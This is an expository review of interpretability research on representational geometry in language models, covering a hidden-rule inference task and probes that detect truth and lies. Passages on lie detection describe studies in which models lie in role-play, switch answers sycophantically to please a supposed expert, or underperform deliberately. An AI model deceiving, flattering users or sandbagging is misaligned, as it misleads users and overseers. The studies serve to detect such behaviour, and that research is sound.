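Zeng and Wang turned the task into text in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (June 2026). Each line has a nonsense word such as "baf", a response (left or right) and a payoff of $25 or $5. A model reads all the earlier lines and the next nonsense word, and its answer is the response to which it gives the higher probability. They ran 30 sessions on each of 11 open-weight base models: four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and seven Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion.

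Unlike in the human task, the text always shows the correct response, whatever the model answered. After a switch, a person finds out that a response earned no reward, whereas a model reads a line that contradicts the earlier ones.

The models showed inference in a much smaller share of sessions than people did. Zeng and Wang compared activations in sessions with and without it, using the same eight conditions, 35 groupings and 16 splits. They also ran a simpler test, training on two of the nonsense words and testing on the other two. These are the results for the rule just before the model answers:

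| | Without inference | With inference |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding, eight conditions | 73% | 86% |
| CCGP, 16 splits | 58% | 67% |
| Parallelism score, eight conditions | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Decoding, pairs of words | 79% | 86% |
| CCGP, between pairs of words | 75% | 85% |
| Parallelism score, pairs of words | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The increase was largest in the top third of the layers, where CCGP over the 16 splits rose by 16 points. Scores for the word itself were near their maximum in both kinds of session.

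CCGP with inference is 67% by one method and 85% by the other, probably because of a side effect of the 16 splits. In 12 of them, the two conditions left out involve different words. If these are "baf" under rule 1 and "teq" under rule 2, for example, the training data contain "baf" only under rule 2 and "teq" only under rule 1. A decoder can then learn to predict the rule from the word, but those predictions are wrong in the test. If the activations coded only the word, accuracy would be about 0% in these 12 splits and 50% in the other four, or 12.5% overall. The floor for CCGP can therefore be far below 50%.

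Two of Zeng and Wang's results fit this explanation. In one experiment, CCGP was only 29% in the lower layers of the untrained models. CCGP for the rule also partly recovered when they removed the directions that code the word, response and payoff, but not when they removed random directions. The same effect could have lowered the score for the rule in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, where activity after the image also carried information about which image it was.

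Some of the increase with inference probably comes from the rule being easier to decode. Between pairs of words, the ceiling rose from 79% to 86%. The formula for transfer accuracy suggests that, with the overlap unchanged, this rise would have increased CCGP from 75% to about 83%, most of the way to the observed 85%.

Model size is a bigger problem, because larger models showed inference far more often (a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of size) and the rule was also easier to decode in them. Zeng and Wang tested significance by shuffling the "with" and "without" labels across all sessions, not within each model, so the comparison may partly be between large and small models. However, they also report that in sessions with inference, the rule's geometry was weaker on trials the model got wrong, which is harder to attribute to size.

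Before the next word appears, Zeng and Wang's CCGP for the rule was 91% with inference and 88% without it, but these scores are less informative than they look. Decoders could barely identify the word at this point, so Zeng and Wang appear to have sorted the data by the upcoming trial. The next word is random and the model hasn't read it yet, so the four conditions under each rule differ only by chance. Leaving one out therefore doesn't test transfer to a new condition, and CCGP should nearly equal ordinary decoding accuracy, which was 92% with inference and 90% without it. Bernardi and colleagues avoided this problem by using the previous trial instead.

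### Changing the geometry by training

Zeng and Wang also trained the models in two ways. First, they fine-tuned the models on transcripts of the task that used different nonsense words. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16% to 76%. Over all layers, CCGP for the rule rose from 59% to 67%, and the parallelism score rose from 0.48 to 0.64. This shows that the geometry and the ability can develop together, but learning the task could have produced both.

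The second method rewarded the model for making the arrows for the rule, the response and the payoff parallel, and did not train it to predict text. Inference then appeared in 43% of sessions, and accuracy on the first new word after a switch rose from 45% to 63%. Applying the training only to the higher layers raised this accuracy by 21 points, while applying it only to the lower layers raised it by 5, which was not significant.

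This is the study's best evidence that the geometry matters, but the model might have improved because training made the rule easier to read, whether or not the arrows were parallel. To draw the arrows, the training procedure sorts trials by the true rule and the correct response, so the model receives information about the right answers even though it never has to produce them. A good control would use the same labels to make the rule readable without making the arrows parallel. An interchange intervention on the part of the activations that codes the rule would be a more direct test.

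### Whether anything uses the geometry, and how far it extends

A high CCGP establishes that a linear decoder trained on some of the conditions would work on the rest, but it doesn't establish that the brain or model contains such a decoder. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a monkey could infer switches from a large lookup table of trial sequences, without representing the rule in a form that generalizes across conditions. Their digit network could also have reported any of the 35 groupings, including the 33 that didn't pass the CCGP test.

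Alleman and colleagues found that geometry can differ between networks that have learned the same task. They trained small networks, using either tanh or ReLU activation functions, to sort four clusters of points into two classes. The class was easy to decode from both kinds of network, but CCGP and the parallelism score were higher with tanh. ReLU networks kept more of the inputs' arrangement.

The timing of the measurements is another reason for caution. The monkeys had to infer the rule just after it changed, but the analysis left out the first few trials after each switch. Zeng and Wang used correct trials from the whole session, most of which came well after a switch. Both studies therefore mainly measured how the rule was represented once it was established.

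The "unseen" combinations are also missing only from the decoder's training data. The monkeys had experienced all eight conditions many times, and Bernardi and colleagues say they assume that transfer to familiar conditions is a good proxy for transfer to new ones. To test this directly, they propose taking an animal that has learned the two rules and teaching it a new cue for each, using only three of the four images. If the geometry survives this learning, the animal should respond correctly the first time a new cue appears with the fourth image.

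Researchers can easily run tests like this on language models. They could train a decoder on transcripts about "left" and "right", then test it on transcripts about "up" and "down" or on a reversal described in ordinary prose, much as work on truth holds out a whole subject area. The 16 splits can't replace such a test, because every condition in them comes from the same session and uses the same four words and layout.

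## True and false statements: negation, opposites and what wording alone predicts

Researchers who look for representations of truth in language models hold out whole subjects from training to test their decoders. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) established this approach with short templated statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). One set of statements is about which countries cities are in, one is about the English meanings of Spanish words, and two compare numbers, using "larger than" and "smaller than". Two more sets add "not" to the statements about cities and translations. Marks and Tegmark wanted to study how a model represents truth, not how many facts it has learned, so they avoided statements that their three Llama 2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) were likely to get wrong.

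To decide which activations to probe, they asked a model to label the statement that Chicago is in Canada and replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same statement about Toronto. Replacing them at a few places, including the end of the statement, made the model more likely to answer "TRUE", so they trained their probes on the activations at the full stop.

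Marks and Tegmark's preferred probe uses the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. After training on both kinds of number comparison, it correctly classified 97% of the Spanish translations in the two larger models. After training on the statements about cities and their negations, it correctly classified 96% of the negated translations in the 13-billion-parameter model and 99% in the 70-billion-parameter model. They concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of factual statements linearly.

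They subtracted each set's average activation before applying a probe, which removes the kind of uniform shift that can push accuracy down to 50%. This is reasonable for testing directions, but someone checking a single new statement would not have that average. The subtraction also puts the boundary in the right place only because about half the statements in each set are true.

### When a sentence contains "not"

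A few months earlier, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had shown in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* why a test on negated statements matters. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network trained on mostly affirmative statements about several subjects, and applied it to a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. The training data included no scientific statements. The probe was 81% to 83% accurate on these, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated scientific statements, which is worse than guessing.

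The probe had probably relied on something that goes with truth in affirmative sentences and against it in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest one candidate, which is how closely the terms in a sentence are associated:

| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | Close |
| Paris is in Japan | False | Distant |
| Paris is not in France | False | Close |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | Distant |

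A probe for association would classify both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose to only 53–60%, which they took as further evidence that the probes had not found truth. However, the training data included about 16,000 of the original statements, so a probe could ignore negation and still classify nearly all of its training examples correctly. Marks and Tegmark used equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements and had far more success.

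A more general worry about labels is that researchers can train only on statements whose truth they can establish, and such statements have other things in common. A probe that picked out statements that are "true and commonly believed", or true and easy to check online, would score just as well as one that picked out true statements. Better training sets can exclude some of these alternatives, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that they can exclude all of them.

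One method for training probes without labels looks for a direction that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it, the probes at two of three layers learned to detect negation rather than truth, which satisfies the requirement almost perfectly. These probes identified true statements with only 55% to 57% accuracy.

### Two directions in place of one

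Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements by splitting the truth direction in two:

activation ≈ topic average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, also points toward the true statements when they are affirmative, but toward the false ones when they contain a negation. If a probe is trained only on affirmative statements, p is always 1, so the probe can't separate the two directions and learns their sum.

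In the table about Paris, τ·p is 1 when the association is close and −1 when it is distant. The polarity-sensitive direction could therefore represent association rather than truth.

Bürger and colleagues fitted a general direction and a polarity-sensitive direction to activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, using affirmative and negated statements on five subjects, and tested them on a sixth. The general direction classified both kinds of statement accurately. The polarity-sensitive direction did well on affirmative statements but got nearly every negated one wrong. The team found the same structure in Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B.

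It is not very surprising that one direction works for both affirmative and negated statements. Suppose a model has two unrelated truth directions at right angles, one for each kind of statement. The direction halfway between them separates true from false in both cases, and keeps 71% of the distance between the true and false averages. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that such a pair would span the same plane as t_G and t_P. Other kinds of statement provide better evidence for a general direction. The direction worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in its training data, and true and false number comparisons separated along t_G but not along t_P.

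The two-direction account also predicts how a probe trained on affirmative statements will do on negated ones. If t_G and t_P are at right angles and have lengths g and h, the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions is:

cos t = (g² − h²) / (g² + h²)

When the general truth direction and the polarity-sensitive direction are equally strong, the cosine is zero and transfer is at chance. A probe can then fail completely on negated statements even if the model has a general truth direction. This case is the tetrahedron from the hidden-rule task, where the third coordinate was also the product of the other two. When the polarity-sensitive direction is stronger, the cosine is negative and the probe's predictions reverse.

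### From reversed to aligned across the layers

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the negation test at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on other affirmative statements. In layers 4 to 10, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements, which means they ranked almost every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers, they ranked the negated statements correctly too.

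The two-direction account fits these results well. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. Using these shares as h² and g² gives a cosine of about −0.58. With that cosine and an AUROC of 0.999 on affirmative statements, the transfer formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.04 on negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction explained about a third of the variance, so the cosine is about zero. In later layers the general direction was stronger.

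Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how it represents truth. They also say that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, which isn't quite right. Negated statements all have the same polarity, so a probe that detected only the word "not" would have an AUROC of 0.5 on them. An AUROC near 0 requires a feature that varies among negated statements and is negatively correlated with their truth, as association is.

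Marks and Tegmark had noticed the same progression when they plotted activations from the 13-billion-parameter model. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite for affirmative and negated sentences. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and finally they aligned. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma report something similar in *How Context Shapes Truth* for statements with and without added context. The two truth directions are roughly at right angles in early layers and converge in the middle ones.

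Even the later layers don't have a single direction that works for every statement. At layer 25, Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." Its AUROC was 0.57 on similar statements with five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city statements. Longer lists require counting but also make the sentences longer, and the study can't fully separate these effects. The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact and "Answer:" after it, the direction was almost at right angles to the original one.

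### Why reversed transfer is not failed transfer

A probe with an AUROC of 0 separates the two classes perfectly, and reversing its answers would make them all correct. Its direction still carries information about the target in the new context, but with the opposite sign.

Transfer at chance is harder to interpret than transfer below chance. The codes in the two contexts may be at right angles, two features may cancel out, or the new context may contain no information about the target. If the measure is accuracy, a uniform shift could also be the cause. As long as the scatter is similar in both classes, none of these would push a score reliably below chance, so a reversed score rules them out. It also suggests looking for a feature whose relationship with the target flips, and training on examples where the feature and the target vary independently.

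Some common ways of reporting results would hide a reversal. An AUROC of 1 on one set and 0 on another averages to 0.5, which looks like no transfer. A test for above-chance transfer doesn't distinguish 0 from 0.5 either. The joint test that Soto and Narasiwodeyar used on visual cortex would classify the early-layer result as evidence of a context-specific code, even though the same direction separates true from false in both kinds of sentence.

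A score below chance can also be an artifact of the experiment's design, as with some of the train-test splits in the hidden-rule task. Negated statements can have a similar effect if they reuse the city and country pairs from the training set, because each pair then has the opposite label from the one the probe learned.

### What wording alone predicts

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calculated how much of Marks and Tegmark's results wording alone could explain. Garg used ordinary classifiers, with no language model, whose only input was short runs of words and letters from each statement. For a transfer test, Garg trained the classifier on the same training set as the probe, then applied it unchanged to the new set. Its accuracy on the new set is the transfer floor.

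Within a single set, the floor was near chance for most subjects. For statements about cities it was 46%, partly because Marks and Tegmark had chosen the false countries so that no country appeared mostly in true or mostly in false statements. But it was 99% for "larger than" and 97% for "smaller than", because the number words largely determine the answer. A high score for a probe trained and tested on one of these sets therefore says very little about truth. The transfer results are more informative:

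| Trained on | Tested on | Wording floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than + smaller than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities + negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The two transfers to translations support Marks and Tegmark. Probes trained on statements about numbers or cities are almost perfect on statements about Spanish vocabulary, while a baseline that uses only wording is at chance because the wording it learned doesn't help there.

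A classifier trained only on the wording of "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong. It can learn which numbers make a "larger than" statement true, but the same numbers make a "smaller than" statement false. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe does almost the same, scoring 0.07. It probably tracks which number is bigger, regardless of which comparison the sentence makes.

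In the 70-billion-parameter model the score is 0.55, barely better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. The improvement should be measured from 0.50 rather than from the floor, and Garg doesn't compute a normalized score when the floor is well below chance. The result also qualifies one of Marks and Tegmark's claims. In their plots of this model, the two kinds of comparison separate along a common direction, but a probe trained on one kind could not classify the other.

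The lowest score of 0.35 for negated cities has a different cause. The negated set repeats every pair from the original set with the label reversed, and the classifier that Garg's procedure selected had memorized some of those pairs. A linear classifier scored 0.47. Memorized pairs might also have lowered the larger model's score of 0.37, or Marks and Tegmark may have picked a layer where the polarity-sensitive direction was still stronger. The smaller model scored 0.75, so a larger model doesn't always have the more general direction at the layer tested.

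Wording accounts for nearly all of the accuracy of some other published probes. Garg examined probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. The probes designed to read these attributes were 94% to 98% accurate, and classifiers that saw only the wording were 92% to 98% accurate.

### Plausibility and common belief

A wording floor leaves out what the model learned in pretraining, which includes both facts and which sequences of words are likely. For the translations, the probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with its truth at 0.95. A probe that detects only plausibility could therefore do very well on them, and the gap between 0.49 and 0.97 doesn't rule this out.

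Negated statements are a better test of whether a probe detects truth or only plausibility. A model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in", so the likely negated statements tend to be false. The correlation between likelihood and truth is −0.63 for negated cities and −0.89 for negated translations. Marks and Tegmark trained a plausibility probe on ordinary text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. It was accurate on the un-negated translations but worse than chance on some other sets, especially those where likely statements tend to be false.

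The scores of 0.96 and 0.99 on negated translations are therefore the strongest evidence in the study, because neither wording nor plausibility can explain them. Truth in these statements depends on the product of association and the presence of "not". A linear probe can only add the two, so it could not have computed that product, and the model must already have combined them.

These results don't separate truth from common belief because, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, the true statements they used are also uncontroversial. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests how a truth direction could arise. They trained a very small model on data in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Telling the two apart helps predict what comes next, and the model learned to separate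 them linearly after it had memorized the individual facts. A direction that forms this way would presumably follow what reliable texts agree on, even when those texts are wrong.

Newer lie-detection probes have the same problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many failed, and the researchers call for training data in which truth varies independently of the concepts that usually accompany it.

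Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. They added it to the activations for false translations, subtracted it for true ones, and checked whether the model's labels changed. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it does a true one, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction derived from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for false statements and 0.97 for true ones. A logistic regression probe trained on the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified translations about as well as the direction did.

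But the direction derived from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it is generally a poor guide to truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and plausibility almost coincide for translations. The intervention shows that later layers respond to the direction, but it is only weak evidence that the direction represents truth rather than plausibility. Repeating the intervention on the negated translations would be a stronger test, because the two explanations predict opposite results there.

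### Perfect scores with a surface cue

Two studies from 2026 show how a probe can transfer perfectly across subjects when a cue in the prompt stays the same. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes to distinguish lies from honest answers in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. All six transfers between subjects had an AUROC of 1.000. But every lie came from the same role-play template, while every honest answer came from a short, direct question, and Nyoma concedes that the probes may have learned this difference. A classifier that checked the prompt for the role-play instructions would also score 1.000, so these tests cannot show that a probe detects anything beyond those instructions.

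Nyoma also moved probes between model families, using a method that doesn't require the models to share a set of directions. The average AUROC was 0.933, and it fell to 0.821 when the method of eliciting lies also changed. The prompt format may therefore explain some but not all of the original result. A cleaner test, which Nyoma leaves for future work, would change only the format within a single model.

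*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) trained probes to tell whether a moral question asks about a rule or about consequences, and tested them on new wording as well as on held-out questions from the same benchmarks. In the training data, rule questions typically begin "Given the social rule that" and consequence questions "Considering the outcomes and effects". On the held-out questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 100% accurate, but so were classifiers given only the words.

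Shi then wrote 32 new items without the old phrasing. The probe classified 19 correctly, and guessing would do at least that well about 19% of the time. The word-based classifiers got 16 and 14 right, and a hand-written list of keywords got 24. With so few items, the keywords' lead over the probe could be luck. But the keywords gave a higher baseline than either trained classifier, so a baseline can be too low because nobody has tried the right cue.

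Shi also left out one source of questions at a time and tested the probe on it. Accuracy was 90% or 100% on three of the four sources and 52% on the fourth, where both kinds of question begin with the same words.

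## Truth across subjects and kinds of lying: what failed transfer and joint training show

Probes trained on statements about cities can work on statements about Spanish vocabulary, but both sets consist of short factual sentences. Researchers disagree about whether models represent truth the same way across wider differences, such as those between trivia and arithmetic, or between a false statement and an answer that a model changes to please the user. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that probes mostly fail to transfer between tasks, and concluded that language models have several "irreconcilable" geometries of truth. Ying, Ravfogel, Kriegeskorte and Hase answered in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (February 2026) that failed transfer may only mean that a probe has missed a direction the contexts share. They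 trained a single probe on all their contexts, found that it worked in every one, and concluded that general truth directions exist.

Probes can fail to transfer between contexts that share a direction, and a jointly trained probe can succeed on contexts that share nothing, so neither result shows whether the contexts share a direction.

### Seven tasks and a low cosine

Azizian and colleagues had three small models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and maths. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct, and the researchers trained a probe on each dataset to predict that judgement from the answering model's activations at the end of the answer. In their main example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but not between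 those sets and the biology and maths datasets.

The probe here predicts whether the model's own answer is right, not whether a given statement is true. It could do this by detecting signs that the question is hard, and those signs may have little in common between maths and trivia. This difference could explain the failures to transfer, even if the model represents truth the same way in both subjects.

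The case for orthogonal geometries rests mainly on the probes' weights. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues describe as nearly orthogonal. But in a space of 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even 0.2 would be unlikely by chance. They also trained sparse probes, which set most weights to zero, and found that most pairs shared less than 15% of their non-zero weights. This is also weak evidence, because when several activations carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the rest. Two probes can therefore use different activations to read the same signal.

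Their plot of the activations shows a separate cluster for most tasks, so the tasks shift the activations. Correct and incorrect answers could still differ in the same way inside each cluster.

The choice of layer might also matter. Poulis and colleagues found that probes can separate true from false statements only at later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts, and that no single layer was best for every task. But Azizian and colleagues got similar results at the last layer and three quarters of the way through the model, so a poor choice of layer probably isn't the main cause.

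### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

The datasets in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cover five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. The ethical statements came from an existing benchmark, and Gemini 3 Pro generated the rest.

The researchers added two unusual kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, they first asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct multiple-choice science questions to find out what it believed. They then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favored a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted that answer as a lie. In the matching honest example, the same expert favored the model's original answer.

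For expectation-inverted lying, the researchers prompt the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects falsehoods, so they count true statements as lies.

Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 within each domain. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also transferred well to the other four, and to some existing tests of deception involving insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play. These probes scored only about 0.55 on the two unusual kinds of lie. Transfer in the other direction also failed, and the probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

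The labels in the expectation-inverted set could explain the 0.28. The set's "honest" examples are false statements, so a probe that partly learned literal truth from them would learn it with the wrong sign. The 0.55 is more surprising, because a probe for literal truth should have scored close to 0 on this set if the prompt had left the model's representation of truth unchanged. The prompt apparently changes how the model represents the statements, but not enough to make the probe track honesty as the researchers define it.

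The sycophantic examples may not all be lies, because a model that defers to an expert may have changed its mind. It would then be reporting its new belief, which a good lie detector should not flag. The model switched its answer only 8.5% of the time, and less often when it had been confident. The researchers repeated the analysis using only the questions the model had originally answered correctly, and the results barely changed. This makes a sincere change of mind less likely but doesn't rule it out.

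The good transfer among the kinds of truth could partly come from wording. Gemini 3 Pro made the false statements by changing true ones, sometimes adding "not", so they probably contain more negations. If half of the false statements contained a negation and none of the true ones did, this cue alone would give an AUROC of 0.75. The cue couldn't explain the 0.99 that the probe for definitional truth reached on empirical statements, but a wording floor would show how much of the weaker transfers it explains.

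### A cosine that restates the transfer score

The probes for definitional and empirical truth transferred almost perfectly even though the ordinary cosine between their weights was close to zero. Across all pairs of domains, the ordinary cosine accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the covariance-weighted version from the first section accounted for 98%. For probes with weights a and b, its formula is

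cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. A probe's score for an activation x is the weighted sum a·x. Over the test data, the covariance between the two probes' scores is aᵀΣb, and the variances of their scores are aᵀΣa and bᵀΣb. The weighted cosine is therefore the ordinary correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same test examples.

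This makes the 98% much less impressive. Probe b was trained on the test domain and is almost always right there, so its scores nearly reproduce the labels. A probe whose scores correlate with b's must then also correlate with the labels, and AUROC roughly measures that correlation.

The near-perfect straight line, which the paper leaves to future work to explain, follows from the same fact. Suppose b reproduces the labels exactly, the two classes are equally large, and a's scores follow a bell curve within each class. If r is the correlation, a's AUROC is 0.67 at r = 0.3, 0.79 at r = 0.5 and 0.92 at r = 0.7. Up to about r = 0.8, the AUROC stays within about 0.01 of the line 0.5 + 0.6r.

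So the weighted cosine mostly gives the same information as the transfer score. It doesn't explain why two probes agree, which could be because both detect negation. But the comparison does undermine the argument from low cosines. In Azizian and colleagues' data, the ordinary cosine accounted for only 35% of the variation in how much a probe lost on transfer, and they took this as evidence that orthogonal directions caused the failures. Since probes with almost orthogonal weights can give nearly identical scores, low cosines add no evidence beyond the failures themselves.

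### What one probe for every domain can prove

The jointly trained probe did about as well in each domain as the best single-domain probe, including on the two unusual kinds of lie. To see what this implies, suppose there are eight domains and the model represents truth in each along a separate direction, at right angles to the other seven. As in the first section's example, the averages for "true" and "false" are one unit from the center, on opposite sides, but with noise of 0.2. A probe trained in one domain would be almost 100% accurate there and 50% accurate in the other seven.

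The sum of the eight directions, scaled to length one, has a cosine of 1/√8, or about 0.35, with each domain's direction. Its accuracy in every domain is therefore Φ(0.35 / 0.2), or about 96%. Joint training can find this sum, and someone who saw only its scores would mistake it for a general truth direction.

For comparison, suppose each domain's direction has a common part, which makes up 10% of its squared length, while the rest is specific to the domain. The table gives the accuracy in one domain for probes trained on different sets of domains:

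| | Trained on one other domain | Trained on the seven others | Trained on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 50% | 50% | 96% |
| 10% shared | 69% | 85% | 99% |

The second row supports half of the reply to Azizian and colleagues. A probe trained on one domain does rather badly on others even though a shared direction exists, because most of what it learned is specific to that domain. Training on seven domains strengthens the shared part relative to the domain-specific parts. But the last column hardly differs between the rows, so success after training on every domain is poor evidence of anything shared. The middle column separates the two cases, and researchers can measure it only by leaving the whole test domain out of training.

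The joint probe learned the expectation-inverted set along with all the other domains, even though the labels in that set run opposite to literal truth. This may be because the model has a general representation of honesty that takes the user's expectations into account. But if the model had a separate direction for each domain, a joint probe could fit any pattern of reversed labels equally well. Researchers could check this by reversing the labels in half of the domains and measuring how much the joint probe's accuracy drops.

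Azizian and colleagues also trained a joint probe on all seven of their tasks, and it did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. This result is consistent with the tasks sharing a direction and with their sharing none. They argue that the directions must be nearly orthogonal, since overlapping ones would have interfered with one another when added. Directions that point in opposite ways would interfere, but those that point the same way reinforce one another. The sum of seven identical probes, for example, is the same probe with larger weights.

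Part of the dispute is about definitions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* defines truth directions by what a probe can decode along them, so the sum of eight unrelated directions would count as domain-general. The paper suggests that its general directions may be "superpositions of domain-specific ones". If so, they give a useful detector for all the domains, but the domains don't share a representation even in the weakest sense, alignment.

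### Leaving out a whole dataset or task

The largest held-out test is older than either paper and comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They sorted 49 datasets into 17 kinds of task, trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 of these using Llama-2-7B-chat, and tested them on eight datasets from the other three: short-answer questions, summarization and sentence completion. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, was 82% accurate on TruthfulQA and 54% accurate on the eight test datasets. Two types of probe trained on the 41 datasets were 69% and 70% accurate on the same eight. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65%.

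The variety of training tasks seems to have mattered more than the amount of data. Accuracy generally rose with the number of tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

Since nothing from the test tasks was in the training data, a sum of unrelated directions can't explain the 70%, but a shared artifact might. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the false answers for both training and testing, so a probe could have learned to recognize its style. The sentence-completion datasets are a partial check because they are multiple-choice and come with their own wrong endings. The two probes averaged 66% and 68% on them, so GPT-4 Turbo's style isn't the whole explanation. However, the right ending to a story is the most plausible one rather than a true one, and on one of the three datasets, a baseline that used only the probability of each ending beat both probes.

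Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test in *The Confidence Manifold*. They gave models questions or claims with correct and incorrect answers from TruthfulQA, SciQ (science), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (fact-checking). They trained probes on three datasets at a time and tested them on the fourth. The table shows average AUROCs on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. The ceiling is the average score of probes trained and tested on the same dataset, calculated from the paper's separate results for each dataset.

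| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on the three others | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

For Qwen2-7B, a probe that had never seen the test dataset came within three points of the ceiling. This is much better evidence of a shared direction than any score from a probe trained on everything. The GPT-2 models gained little, but the cause is unclear because they are smaller than the other models and also not instruction-tuned. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because an appendix gives higher scores for the TruthfulQA probes, averaging 0.65 instead of 0.53 for Qwen2-1.5B.

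Cho and colleagues attribute the improvement to joint training, but the training sets differ in content as well as number. In the simple model above, three equally related training sets can increase the distance between the classes, measured in standard deviations, by a factor of at most √3, or about 1.7. In Qwen2-7B it roughly tripled, probably because SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER are more like one another than any of them is like TruthfulQA. It would be fairer to compare joint training with the best of the three single training sets. If a probe trained only on SciQ did nearly as well on CommonsenseQA, the shared direction might be specific to ordinary questions rather than represent truth in general.

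The averages leave out a fifth dataset, HaluEval, on which probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the directions for the two datasets being nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.08. But orthogonal directions wouldn't produce a reversed score like 0.18. HaluEval also may not be a good test of truth. The smallest GPT-2 scored 0.98 when trained and tested on it, compared with 0.58 on SciQ and 0.55 on CommonsenseQA. A model that weak probably doesn't know the answers, so the wrong ones must differ from the right ones in some superficial way.

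Transfer sometimes fails because the probe has learned a lot that is specific to its training dataset. This happened with the probe that Cho and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA. When they reduced the activations to the five dimensions most closely related to correctness in TruthfulQA before training the probe, transfer to the other three datasets improved by 10 to 14 points.

Azizian and colleagues report that probes did substantially worse on each task when trained on the other six. Some information still transferred, since these probes accepted on average 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the wrong ones. A stricter procedure cut the wrong answers accepted to 9%, but the correct ones accepted also fell to 24%. The researchers also combined the six other probes, using the seventh task's own labels to choose the best weights, but the combination still did worse than a probe trained on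 that task. This shows that part of the code lies outside the directions the other probes found, as one would expect if codes overlap only partly.

### Sycophancy before and after post-training

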